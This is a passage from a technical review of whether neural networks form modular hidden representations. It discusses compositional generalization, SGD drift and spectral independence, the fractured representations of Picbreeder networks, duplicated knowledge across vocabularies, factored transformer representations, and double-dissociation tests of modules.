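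These networks infer factors rather than generate images, but the same lesson applies to image generators. Identifying the relevant factors isn't enough if the answer depends on how they interact. A generator with a separate hidden variable for each factor still needs later layers that combine them correctly.

### Mixed layers and poor generalization

The hidden layers mixed x and y, and the outputs were wrong for new combinations. Liang and colleagues argue that the first finding helps to explain the second, although the two are logically separate.

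Mixing in the hidden layers and failure on new inputs can each occur without the other. The mixed toy network would be correct for a combination of hair and pose absent from its training data, because its output layer undoes the mixing for all values. Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it produced a blend of the pictures at the two ends of the gap. Memorising pictures was enough to cause this failure. Angle was the only factor, so there was nothing to mix it with, and the hidden layers showed no significant warping.

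In the bump task, memorising might cause both problems. A network that stores pictures of particular positions doesn't need to keep x and y separate in its hidden layers, and it has no stored picture for a new position. The remedies made the internal patterns more orderly and the outputs better, but they also made memorising harder or less useful, so their success fits this explanation as well as the one in which mixing causes the failure. A better test would change how mixed one hidden layer is and nothing else about the network.

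### Larger networks and more varied training

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with ordinary fully connected networks. Each of their tasks is a small function, built by choosing a few weight matrices from a fixed set, adding them in different proportions and applying ReLU. The network receives a data point and a description of which matrices make up the task, and must compute the task's output. The researchers held out some of the combinations for testing.

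Generalization improved as Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of training tasks and, given enough data, the size of the network. In the best cases it was essentially perfect. The number of training tasks needed to generalize grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They also prove that a network can approximate all the tasks to a given accuracy with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of building blocks, whereas memorizing every combination takes exponentially more capacity. Whether training always finds such a compact solution remains an open question.

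When the networks generalized, a linear probe could recover the building blocks from the hidden activations, even for held-out tasks and whether or not the inputs were disentangled. In one version, the network received the list of building blocks directly. A probe on its third layer scored an R² of 0.95, and the network's outputs for held-out tasks scored 1.00. In another version, the network received only examples of the task's inputs and outputs and had to infer the building blocks. A linear probe on these examples did worse than guessing the average (R² −0.23), but a probe on the third layer scored 0.90 and the outputs scored 0.97.

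Disentangled inputs were not sufficient either. When networks given the direct list failed to generalize, their deeper layers had lost the information that the input supplied. In both the opposing result and the bump experiments, the networks that failed did not keep the inputs separate. The results differ on how common this failure is and whether preventing it requires a special architecture or special data.

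Several things could explain the difference. Redhardt and colleagues used many building blocks and networks with up to about a million weights or more, while the bump networks had two coordinates and about 315,000 weights. Redhardt and colleagues also usually held out a share of all the combinations, while Liang and colleagues removed a solid block with no training examples inside it. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, generalization suffered if some building blocks never appeared in training, appeared only with one another, or were very rare. The bump training set avoids the first two problems, but the network still failed, so avoiding them isn't always enough.

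In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to name two properties of a picture, such as its colour and shape. They controlled which combinations appeared in training to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its variety. When they quadrupled the number of pictures but kept the same few combinations, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on new ones. Showing more of the possible combinations helped much more, and once training covered over three quarters of them, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most data sets. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best stage of each training run by its score on the test pictures.

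They also found that a readable factor is not necessarily a usable one. When training covered between a quarter and three quarters of the combinations, a probe fitted to all the combinations could identify each property almost perfectly. The classifier itself managed only 60–80% on combinations it had not seen. With the most varied training, the hidden layer came close to an additive arrangement, in which the activations for a red square are the sum of one vector for red and another for square. In that arrangement three combinations determine a fourth:

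red square = red circle + blue square − blue circle.

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network's representation is exactly the sum of one vector for each property's value, and those vectors are independent enough, two training combinations for each value are enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right. In their experiments, the vectors for the two properties were also nearly at right angles. Large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 had this structure only partly.

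Redhardt and colleagues saw a related pattern in four diffusion models that generate images. They wrote prompts that combined several concepts, such as an animal with a certain food for eyes and a certain piece of clothing. Each model drew a type of prompt correctly more often when a linear probe could read the concepts more easily from the model's activations. Readability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the model. But some prompts may be harder than others, which could lower both readability and success.

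These results don't establish that the hidden layers have modules. A linear probe can read hair colour from the mixed toy network by averaging its two neurons, but changing either neuron alone also affects the pose. An additive arrangement comes closer to internal disentanglement, because adding the difference between the representations of blue and red should change the colour without changing the shape. Neither team tested this prediction by intervening on the hidden layers.

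### When the inputs decide whether modules form

The geometry of the inputs can also determine whether hidden neurons divide into groups. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to follow rules that depend on context. For example, someone who wants to eat a banana now should choose a ripe one, while someone shopping for later in the week should choose a greener one. The typical network received three relevant features, four irrelevant ones and two context signals, and had to learn between one and twenty such rules.

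Johnston and Fusi varied how these features were presented to the network. At one extreme, the inputs were disentangled, with each feature in its own dimension. At the other, each input dimension represented a particular combination of all the features. Disentangled inputs led some hidden neurons to specialise, with one group active in the first context and nearly silent in the second, and another group doing the reverse. No such groups formed with fully mixed inputs, but if the network had to learn enough rules, its activity in each context still came to occupy a separate subspace.

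A linear output can't apply opposite rules to the same disentangled features. A hidden layer that splits into groups of neurons by context solves this, since each group has to deal with only one rule. For a single rule there may be other ways to divide the problem, but fewer of them work for every rule as the number of rules grows. A linear output can already apply any of the rules to fully mixed inputs, so the hidden layer doesn't need to split. For partly mixed inputs, the groups began to disappear at about the point where the network learned faster from the mixed part of the input than from the disentangled part.

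Disentangled inputs also helped these networks when an irrelevant feature that had stayed constant during training took a new value. The specialised groups of neurons sped up learning of a new context that shared its rules with an old one, but fully mixed inputs could be faster for unrelated contexts. In a later version of the paper, *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) maintain that these groups appear only when the inputs are low-dimensional.

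This is the best evidence that disentangled inputs can encourage order in a hidden layer, but editing a face would require a different kind of order. The groups correspond to contexts rather than to features such as ripeness or size, and within a context the hidden layer still combined the features nonlinearly. The groups would also fail Besserve and colleagues' product test. Each can be active by itself, but the other is then nearly silent, so the combination in which both are active never occurs.

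According to *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), factors get their own neurons if their support in the training data is "sufficiently spread", even if they are not statistically independent. If this is right, leaving some combinations of factor values out of training could change how the hidden neurons divide up the factors, even if the input neurons stay the same.

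## Does ordinary training produce modular hidden layers unaided?

Ordinary training here means gradient descent on an objective that scores only the network's output, perhaps with weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights. Such an objective doesn't explicitly reward modules, but training might favour them anyway. A theory of which of several equivalent solutions gradient descent reaches suggests that it doesn't, as do results from some small networks that generate images. The strongest evidence that it sometimes does comes from transformers that predict sequences.

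### Mechanisms that can change separately

Under the principle of independence of mechanisms, the processes that jointly produce some data neither influence nor carry information about one another, so one can change while the rest stay the same. For example, rearranging the furniture in a room doesn't change the lens of the camera photographing it. Besserve and colleagues based their theory of extrapolation on this principle, including their example of the eye generator, whose first step could be stretched to move the eyes apart. The theory concerns successive steps of a network, such as an early and a late group of layers, not groups of channels side by side in one layer. A network could have either kind of modularity without the other.

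In a variational autoencoder for faces, they used their earlier grouping method to find the channels for hair in the last hidden layer, then reversed the sign of the weights that carry those channels into the picture. This turned the hair pink, and permuting the colour channels as well turned it green or blue. The shape of the haircut, which depends on earlier layers, did not change. Fluorescent hair is very rare or absent in the training photographs, so this edit went beyond the data.

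Good outputs don't guarantee that such edits work, because an invertible map and its inverse can always be inserted between two sufficiently flexible steps without changing the output. Besserve and colleagues add a converse for normalizing flows. If the data determine the overall function from latent inputs to picture, then every pair of steps that fits the data perfectly is the true pair with some such map and its inverse inserted. The full set of equivalent solutions is therefore known in this case, but it remains open which of them training produces.

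### The drift towards equal factors

The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and a fixed input of 1. The network outputs ab, the target is c, and the loss is (c − ab)². If c is 1, the weight pairs (2, ½) and (1, 1) both give zero loss.

Gradient descent in infinitely small steps changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = 2b(c − ab) and db/dt = 2a(c − ab).

Multiplying a's rate of change by a gives the same quantity as multiplying b's rate of change by b, so a² and b² change at the same rate and a² − b² stays constant. The starting weights therefore determine which solution the network reaches and remains at.

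Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data at each step, so the target is noisy. With step size λ and error r on the current sample, one step gives

new (a² − b²) = (a² − b²)(1 − 4λ²r²).

The error keeps fluctuating even after ab has reached the right average, so the gap between a² and b² keeps shrinking. With a step size of 0.01 and noise of variance 1, the gap halves about every 1,700 steps. The weights move along the set of perfect solutions towards a = b = √c, even though the average loss is the same everywhere on that set.

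This drift depends on the details of the algorithm. When Besserve and colleagues simulated an asynchronous version, which updates a before calculating the gradient for b, the weights drifted to a different part of the solution set.

Equal factors do no harm with only two weights, but they can with more. Suppose that a network has four latent inputs of equal power (average square). One step multiplies them by b₁ to b₄, the next multiplies the results by a₁ to a₄, and the true process has

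a² = (1, 1, 4, 4) and b² = (1, 4, 1, 4).

Each value of a² occurs once with each value of b², so knowing one says nothing about the other. Besserve and colleagues measure this with a generic ratio,

⟨a²b²⟩ / (⟨a²⟩⟨b²⟩),

where the brackets mean an average over the four positions. The numerator is the average power of the output. The denominator is what that power would be on average if someone rearranged one step's weights at random, using a set of permutations that imitate stretching. Here the ratio is 6.25 / (2.5 × 2.5) = 1, so the two steps are no better matched than chance would make them.

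Stochastic gradient descent acts on each position separately. It preserves the four products but evens out the factors, so the weights drift to

a² = b² = (1, 2, 2, 4).

The output is the same as before, with powers 1, 4, 4 and 16. But the ratio is now 6.25 / (2.25 × 2.25), or about 1.23, because large weights in one step line up with large weights in the next.

An intervention that rearranges the b² values into the order second, fourth, first, third reveals the difference. In the true process b² becomes (4, 4, 1, 1), and all four outputs have power 4. In the drifted network b² becomes (2, 4, 1, 2), and the output powers are 2, 8, 2 and 8, even though the two networks' outputs matched before the change. Besserve and colleagues prove that this is typical: if the true factors are random and independent, a fully drifted network's ratio tends to a value above 1 as the number of positions grows.

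### Stretching the layers of a face generator

Convolutional layers have an analogous ratio. Any activation map is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, from coarse to fine, and a convolutional filter strengthens some and weakens others. The ratio exceeds 1 when a filter most amplifies the frequencies that are already strongest in its incoming map. Besserve and colleagues call a ratio of 1 "spectral independence".

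In one test on a β-VAE trained on celebrity faces, all the maps of one hidden layer were stretched horizontally by a factor of 1.5, and the later layers then completed the picture. Stretching an intermediate layer after 10,000 training steps gave good results: the eyes moved apart but mostly kept their size, as the toy eye generator would require. Stretching a finer layer, closer to the picture, produced slight vertical artefacts. After 40,000 further steps, these artefacts were stronger, with repeating stripes like those in the toy model. The squared difference between these pictures and ordinary pictures stretched by the same amount also grew during training.

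The researchers then added a penalty that pushes the ratio towards 1, and alternated it with ordinary training steps. The distortion grew much less, and what remained was more localised. This supports the link between spectral independence and extrapolation, but it is weaker evidence that drift caused the damage. The theory describes linear networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas the face generator was nonlinear and trained with Adam, an algorithm that rescales each weight's steps. Longer training also changes a network in many other ways. The researchers suggest that the intermediate layer escaped because its many channels allowed training to reach the same result in several ways.

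The penalty has limits even where the theory applies. In 200 simulations of a small convolutional model that started near the true solution, unpenalised training eventually drove the ratio well above 1. The penalty prevented this and brought the filters closer to the true ones, but after very many steps the filters got worse again. The researchers think further constraints may be needed, which is unsurprising because many wrong pairs of filters can also give a ratio of 1.

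Another of their measurements suggests that ordinary training can produce some modularity unaided. In the decoder trained without the penalty, the ratios for individual filters and maps clustered near 1, meaning that many successive steps were roughly independent by this measure. The ratios were much more spread out in the encoder, which has similar layers in reverse order.

### One skull, two networks

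The two skull networks that Kumar and colleagues compared provide more visual evidence that ordinary training does not produce modular hidden layers unaided. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every position produces the full image, and recording one neuron at every position produces a map of everything that neuron computes.

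The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures and an evolutionary algorithm randomly altered the networks that generated them, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same layered architecture from random weights for 100,000 steps to match the skull image pixel by pixel.

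The two networks produce practically identical pictures, but their neurons' maps differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. Only 24 of its maps are distinct, and the rest are copies carried forward. In the trained network, the maps are irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output.

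Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the evolved network widened the mouth or closed one eye, and most changes kept the picture recognisable and roughly symmetrical. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, while changing a weight in the trained one tended to alter the stem, body and colour together.

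They call the trained networks' organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one regularity, such as the two halves of a face, and entangled because changes that should be independent interfere with one another. The ideal opposite is a unified factored representation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the gap in terms close to those of Besserve and colleagues, saying that two representations can look identical to an observer and still behave differently under intervention.

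The researchers found that networks with only ReLU neurons were fractured too, so the disorder did not come from the original networks' unusual mixture of activation functions, which included sines and bell curves. It was also not just an effect of looking at single neurons. When the researchers re-expressed each layer along its main directions of variation, the maps became only slightly more organised, and changing weights along random directions still produced meaningless distortions.

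The main weakness of the evidence is that each network learned only one picture. The skull's mouth has a single width in the training data, so the data doesn't show that mouth width can vary, and a network can do everything it was trained to do without a control for it. The evolved networks also had an advantage, because people had chosen their ancestors over many generations. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might unify fractured representations, and they do not claim that evolution is the better way to train.

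These sweeps also do not test for modules in the causal sense. Changing a weight alters the network's response to every input, whereas a hybrid changes hidden values in one run. In addition, when a network outputs the colour of one pixel, any colour from the skull is a valid output, so every output can be valid even if the skull is scrambled.

### Replies to the skull experiment

Sheppard and colleagues, including two members of the original team, repeated the butterfly comparison in 2026 and again found irregular maps after ordinary training. Two other follow-up studies that year examined which part of the evolved networks' history mattered.

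In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied the role of architecture by keeping the special wiring of an evolved network, randomising its other weights and training it again. With suitable settings, some of the hidden maps came out symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues had failed in all three attempts to train the skull network's original wiring, so this result seems sensitive to the details. Do and colleagues then started from a fully connected network, repeatedly removed neurons whose maps nearly duplicated another's, and retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its maps more regular. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not make the maps more regular.

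To score the networks, Do and colleagues changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did. The score was highest at a depth that varied by picture, and lower in shallower and deeper networks. But a weight with almost no effect also passes this test, so the score measures how recognizable the subject remains after small changes, not whether each weight controls a separate feature.

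*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with vision-language models. The resulting skull was cruder than Picbreeder's, and changing its network's weights had much less chaotic effects than in the network trained by gradient descent. But changing a single weight never neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. This is one network, so it is only weak evidence that gradual selection accounts for part of the regularity and human choices for more of it.

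### The same text in several vocabularies

Fracture in a language model would mean storing one piece of knowledge several times. Kumar and colleagues offered behavioural signs of this, such as GPT-3 adding up stationery correctly but not farm animals. They noted that GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but its correct answers don't show whether its internal representations had become unified or it had merely learned more cases.

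*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) describes a controlled test that used several copies of a language model's vocabulary. The word "apple" might be token 500 in one copy and token 16,884 in another. Each training passage used one copy. The grammar and facts were the same in all of them, so a model could in principle learn everything once and attach a set of labels for each copy.

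Ordinary training mostly didn't lead models to share knowledge between vocabularies. A 42-million-parameter model with eight vocabularies needed five times as many steps to reach a given accuracy as the same model with one. If nothing learned in one vocabulary had helped with the others, one might expect a factor of about eight. Across six sizes from about one million to one billion parameters, models with more vocabularies also levelled off at a lower accuracy, which suggests that they were using capacity to store duplicate knowledge.

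A solution shared across the vocabularies exists, and gradient descent can stay in it. When Howe and Wingate gave matching words in all the vocabularies the same starting values, the model learned as efficiently as with one vocabulary. They also trained a model on one vocabulary, copied its word values to the others and recovered its performance in 2% of the original number of steps. Training failed to find such a solution from an ordinary random start.

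Adding translations didn't reliably help either. Models trained on passages followed by the same passage in another vocabulary soon translated almost perfectly, but in the smaller models this generally did not reduce the harm from having several vocabularies until there were eight. Strong weight decay lowered that threshold to six when three quarters of the data were translations. In a model with about one billion parameters, translations helped with eight vocabularies once they made up half the data, but did not help with two.

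In a second experiment, which used ordinary words, Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented facts about them as biographies and as questions with answers. A small model trained only on the biographies completed 83.8% of the facts in that format. A model trained on both formats completed 51.5% when each format had its own vocabulary, and only 18.8% when they shared one. Both models trained on the two formats answered the questions almost perfectly, so the formats seem to have competed for space in the model instead of supporting each other.

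The separate vocabularies are a deliberately extreme case, since real languages share names, numbers and many word fragments. Most of the experiments also used small models and a single random start, and the evidence for duplicate storage is largely indirect, based on learning speed and accuracy. Still, these experiments are the clearest case of ordinary training missing a better-organised solution that would also have improved the objective. Duplicate storage also matters in practice, because someone who corrects a fact in one copy may leave the other copy wrong.

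### Five hidden processes in a transformer

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable result in *Transformers learn factored representations*, and explicitly present it as a reason for the optimism that Kumar and colleagues question. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each of the 432 possible combinations has its own token. The network learns to predict the next token from the token numbers alone, with no sign that each stands for five symbols.

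To predict well, the network has to track how likely each process is to be in each of its hidden states, given the past. A process with three hidden states takes two numbers, because the three probabilities add up to one. Tracking five such processes separately takes 10 numbers, while a joint code, which has a probability for every combination of states, takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. When the processes are independent, the 10 numbers lose no information, because the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

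After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the activations. A joint code would need 135 dimensions to reach the same percentage. The networks in the main experiment had only 120 dimensions, so some compression was unavoidable. But lack of space alone doesn't explain the small code, because networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint code, gave similar results.

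A low dimension alone doesn't show that each process has its own subspace. To check for separate subspaces, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and measured which directions the activations moved in. The dimensions of the five sets of directions added up to 14, and the sets together spanned 12, so they overlapped little. The two main directions for each process were nearly perpendicular to those for the others. This separation was already present in the token embeddings, before the network's main layers.

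The processes don't have to be completely independent. In another experiment, each process in a chain depended on the outputs of the earlier ones, but in a way that still allowed each to be tracked separately. The network again kept their representations separate.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers gave each token some chance of being replaced with a random one. An observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, and if it isn't, none of its five symbols carries information about the processes. The best beliefs about the five processes therefore become linked, and tracking each process separately loses information. Even so, at every noise level the networks first settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that number with 20% random tokens, but with more noise they later used more dimensions and predicted better. Early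 training thus favoured separation even where departing from it eventually improved prediction.

Recurrent networks and LSTMs, two older kinds of sequence network, gave partly similar results. Their activations were closer to the separate code than to the joint one, but the match was less clear in wider networks.

The main experiments only read activations and never overwrote them, so they show that the subspaces are geometrically separate but don't test whether they work as modules. There is good reason to expect that they do. If the activations were exactly the sum of five parts, each depending on the history of one process, then swapping one part between two runs would give activations that some real sequence also produces, because any histories of independent processes can occur together. The swap should therefore change the prediction for that process and leave the others unchanged.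 But real activations only approximate this sum, and the later layers might depend on the small remainder. Swapping parts between runs would be an easy way to test this.

### When the data fill their corners

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* gives a theorem about when different factors should be encoded in separate neurons, not just separate subspaces. The theorem covers a linear network that encodes several factors and must reconstruct them perfectly. The activations cannot be negative, as after a ReLU, and the objective penalises large activations and large weights. These constraints are modelled on the brain, where firing rates cannot be negative and activity uses energy.

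Suppose hair colour h and pose p each range from −1 to 1, with an average of zero and no correlation. A neuron that encodes only h or only p must add a constant of 1 to stay non-negative. A mixed neuron that computes h + p needs a constant large enough to offset the lowest value of h + p in the data. In this simplified comparison the other penalties cancel, so the two separate neurons have a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, and the mixed neuron's penalty is the square of its constant.

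If the data include the corner where h and p are both −1, the mixed neuron needs a constant of 2 and incurs a penalty of 4, so separate neurons have the lower penalty. Now suppose the data omit the part of that corner where h + p is below −1.4, which is only 4.5% of the square, while the averages and the correlation stay at zero. The mixed neuron then needs a constant of only 1.4 and incurs a penalty of 1.96, so mixing has the lower penalty.

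The theorem covers any number of factors s₁, s₂ and so on, shifted to average zero and with signs chosen so that each one's minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum. In the best solution, every neuron depends on at most one factor exactly when

(min Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every set of weights w that mixes two or more factors. The first term is the cost of the mixed neuron's constant, the second corrects for correlations, and the right-hand side is the cost of the separate constants. If every pair of factors reaches all four corners of its rectangle, the condition holds, however strongly the factors are correlated.

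This is only analogous to defining a module by Cartesian-product support, because the theorem's condition applies to the factors in the data, while the product test applies to hidden values in a trained network. The theorem's condition is also weaker, since data with a large hole in the middle of the rectangle can still lead to separate neurons even though the factors' support is no longer a product.

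Experiments with nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. In one, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine places it occupied within that region. With ReLU neurons and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden layer used different neurons for the two answers. Removing corner combinations from the training data caused neurons to mix the two. Removing the diagonal combinations, or making the answers correlated while keeping every corner, caused much less mixing.

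The theorem requires perfect reconstruction, so a single rare data point can decide the outcome. When the researchers allowed some error, the best solution ignored very improbable points. A more serious limit is that the network in the pixel experiment separated the two answers only with the added constraints. ReLU and weight decay are common, but most ordinary training does not penalize activity. The result therefore shows how little added constraint may be needed, and on what kind of data, more than it shows that ordinary training is enough.

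### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies examine different kinds of order. Shai and colleagues found separate subspaces, which can exist even if each neuron mixes all five processes. Kumar and colleagues looked mainly at whether neurons and weights follow the regularities of a picture, and Howe and Wingate looked at whether a model learns the same thing twice. A single network could do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

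A preference for small weights can even improve one kind of modularity and damage another. The drift that Besserve and colleagues describe leads to the solution with the smallest total squared weights, which ties successive layers together in their model. In the range theorem, keeping energy low separates neurons within a layer. That separation comes from the penalty on activity combined with the ban on negative values, and the drift model has neither.

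The training data differ at least as much. Shai and colleagues' five processes vary constantly and in every combination, and each token gives information about all five, so a code that represents them separately is both accurate and far smaller. The skull's features, by contrast, never vary. In Howe and Wingate's experiments, the same knowledge would apply to every vocabulary, but each ordinary passage uses only one, so the training data provide little evidence of which words match. Evidently, gradient descent can fail to find a more compact solution when it has no easy path to one.

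Longer training can make hidden layers either more or less modular. The face generator's fine layer responded worse to stretching after longer training, and the transformers with noisy tokens gradually moved away from their separate codes. But when Sheppard and colleagues trained a transformer with ordinary weight decay on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, its activation patterns grew more regular, and they began to do so long before it could solve new examples. The transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but failed on new ones until about step 79,000, when it quickly learned to solve almost all of them, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

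To help separate these explanations, Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two different skulls, then four, then eight and so on, with an extra input that specifies which one to draw. The skulls would all be symmetric but would vary in features such as mouth width. They think the network might at some point switch to a unified representation, but also that adding skulls might only increase fracture and lower the loss.

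## Should modules be sought in neurons, in subspaces or under any transformation?

A transformer can keep five processes in five separate subspaces even if every neuron responds to all five. Whether a hidden layer counts as modular therefore depends on which changes of coordinates a researcher allows before looking for modules. Many trained networks don't look modular if modules must be single neurons, but almost any network counts as modular if every invertible transformation is allowed, including some untrained networks.

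### From neurons to linear maps

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons and encodes hair colour h and pose p. If the neurons' values are h and p, each neuron is already a module. If the values are h + p and h − p, as in the mixed toy network, rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the two properties.

If the values are h and h + p, no rotation can separate hair from pose. Changing the hair moves the activations along (1, 1), and changing the pose moves them along (0, 1). A rotation preserves the 45-degree angle between these directions, so it can't line them up with two perpendicular axes. A more general linear map can separate the properties by subtracting the first value from the second. If the values are h and p + h², no linear map can separate them, because recovering p requires squaring the first value before subtracting it.

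Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define levels of modularity for neurons, rotations and linear maps. They multiply a layer's list of activations, a, by a square matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qa = (s_A, s_B, s_rest).

The first block should serve one function, the second another, and the third should contain everything else. At the strictest level, the matrix Q may only reorder the neurons. At the next level, it may rotate the activation space, which preserves all lengths and angles. At the loosest, it may be any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a limit. The condition number is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any direction divided by the smallest, so it equals 1 for a rotation. Each level allows everything that the stricter ones allow.

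### Removing one function at a time

Saha and colleagues test a division into blocks using double dissociation, a standard borrowed from the study of brain damage. In a double dissociation, damage to one region impairs one function and spares a second, while damage to another region does the reverse. This is stronger evidence that the two functions rely on separate machinery than finding that they activate different regions.

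They applied the test to recurrent networks with 256 neurons. Keeping each trained network fixed, they learned Q together with two linear readouts. One readout had to produce the right answers for task A from s_A alone, and the other had to do the same for task B from s_B. Then they ran the network on held-out trials. At every time step they applied Q, set one block to zero, converted the result back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. Their dissociation index is

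min(D_A, D_B) − max(C_A, C_B),

or zero if this is negative. D_A and D_B are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is missing. C_A and C_B are the drops when the other task's block is missing.

One set of networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report on whichever one a context signal indicated. Intact networks were about 87% accurate on both. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy to 51% on motion and 84% on colour, while removing the colour block reduced it to 85% on motion and 56% on colour. The smaller targeted drop is 31 percentage points and the larger side effect is 4, so the index is about 0.28. This is a strong result, because guessing is right half the time and losing a task completely would therefore lower accuracy by only 37 points. Only linear maps achieved it, while reordering and rotation gave an index near zero for every block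 size tested.

Being able to predict a factor from a direction in a layer doesn't show that the network depends on that direction. In the same networks, an older method found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion and another that best predicted the colour. These directions predicted well, with an R² of about 0.77, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks evidently relied on more dimensions than the one that best predicted each factor.

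Another set of networks each learned eleven tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Networks with the softplus function, a smoothed version of ReLU, had mostly specialised neurons and showed a clear dissociation at every level (0.59 for neurons, 0.73 after rotation and 0.70 after a linear map). The best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation, so the small decline reflects an imperfect search. Networks with tanh, which squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1, had few specialised neurons. Their index was 0.00 for neurons chosen by how much their activity varied in each task, and only 0.08 when the researchers learned a better assignment of neurons. It rose to 0.37 after rotation and 0.47 after a linear map.

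The method did not separate two tasks when one was the same comparison as the other with a delay added, or when they shared a core computation. In these cases the index never exceeded about 0.05, even with the most favourable linear settings. This is reassuring, because the method should not separate tasks that share a mechanism.

A double dissociation shows that each task depends on its own block, but Besserve and colleagues require a different property of a module, which is that its values combine freely with those of the other modules. Setting a block to zero may not test this, because the block may never be zero alongside the values the other blocks take. A closer test in the motion and colour networks would be to swap the motion block's values between two trials and check that only decisions about motion change. Every trial contains both kinds of evidence, so the swap would usually imitate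 a situation the network could face.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in pretrained networks for images and text, but did not remove anything there. They trained Q on pairs of examples that shared one property and differed in another. For images, they repainted 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. They trained Q to place two versions of the same scene close together in the content block, and two scenes in the same style close together in the style block.

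The test set contained 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each picture, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style block, divided by that share in the content block. The content ratio is the share of neighbours with the same scene in the content block, divided by that share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means that the share is the same in both blocks.

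For text, they used paraphrases, which share a meaning, and sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. Each score is the intended block's accuracy at finding a match minus the other block's accuracy, divided by the intended block's accuracy. It is 0 if the two blocks do equally well and 1 if the other block never finds a match.

| Measure | Reordering | Rotation | Linear map |
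|---|---|---|---|
| Style ratio, Swin-Base (images) | 1.10 | 7.23 | 16.08 |
| Content ratio, Swin-Base | 1.02 | 2.56 | 5.26 |
| Syntax score, Pythia 410M (text) | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Meaning score, Pythia 410M | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The text scores are for the single nearest match. The paper's main text attributes them to a larger model, GPT-2 XL, but the table's caption and the appendix both name Pythia 410M. GPT-2 XL scored 0.00 for both syntax and meaning after reordering, and 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning after a linear map.

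Most of the image networks followed the same pattern as Swin-Base, but the ratios for the ResNets, an older convolutional family, stayed at about 1.25 or lower even with linear maps.

The abstract describes ablation as separating content from style and syntax from meaning, but the experiments measured only retrieval. They show that the information is separable, but not that the network uses it separately. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest removing the content block to see whether a network can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

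Retrieval may also exaggerate the advantage of linear maps over rotations. Nearest neighbours depend on distances, and a linear map can enlarge the useful directions within a block and shrink the rest. The ablation test doesn't have this problem, because setting a block to zero removes the same part of the activations however the map has scaled it.

### Can a linear map create the separation?

A linear map on 256 neurons has more than 65,000 adjustable numbers, so it might produce a dissociation that the network does not contain. To test this, Saha and colleagues compared their learned maps with controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. For Swin-Base, training on shuffled content and style labels left both ratios close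 to 1.

They also tried to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from which digit it shows. These two properties can't be independent, because anyone who knows the content also knows the digit. The method that had separated content from style correctly failed to separate them.

These controls are good evidence that the maps find structure already in the networks, but they don't show that the division is complete. Removing the third block, which training had assigned to neither task, reduced accuracy on both motion and colour from 87% to about 72%, so that block contained something both tasks needed. The limit on stretching was also sometimes loose, since some of the image maps had condition numbers around 10,000.

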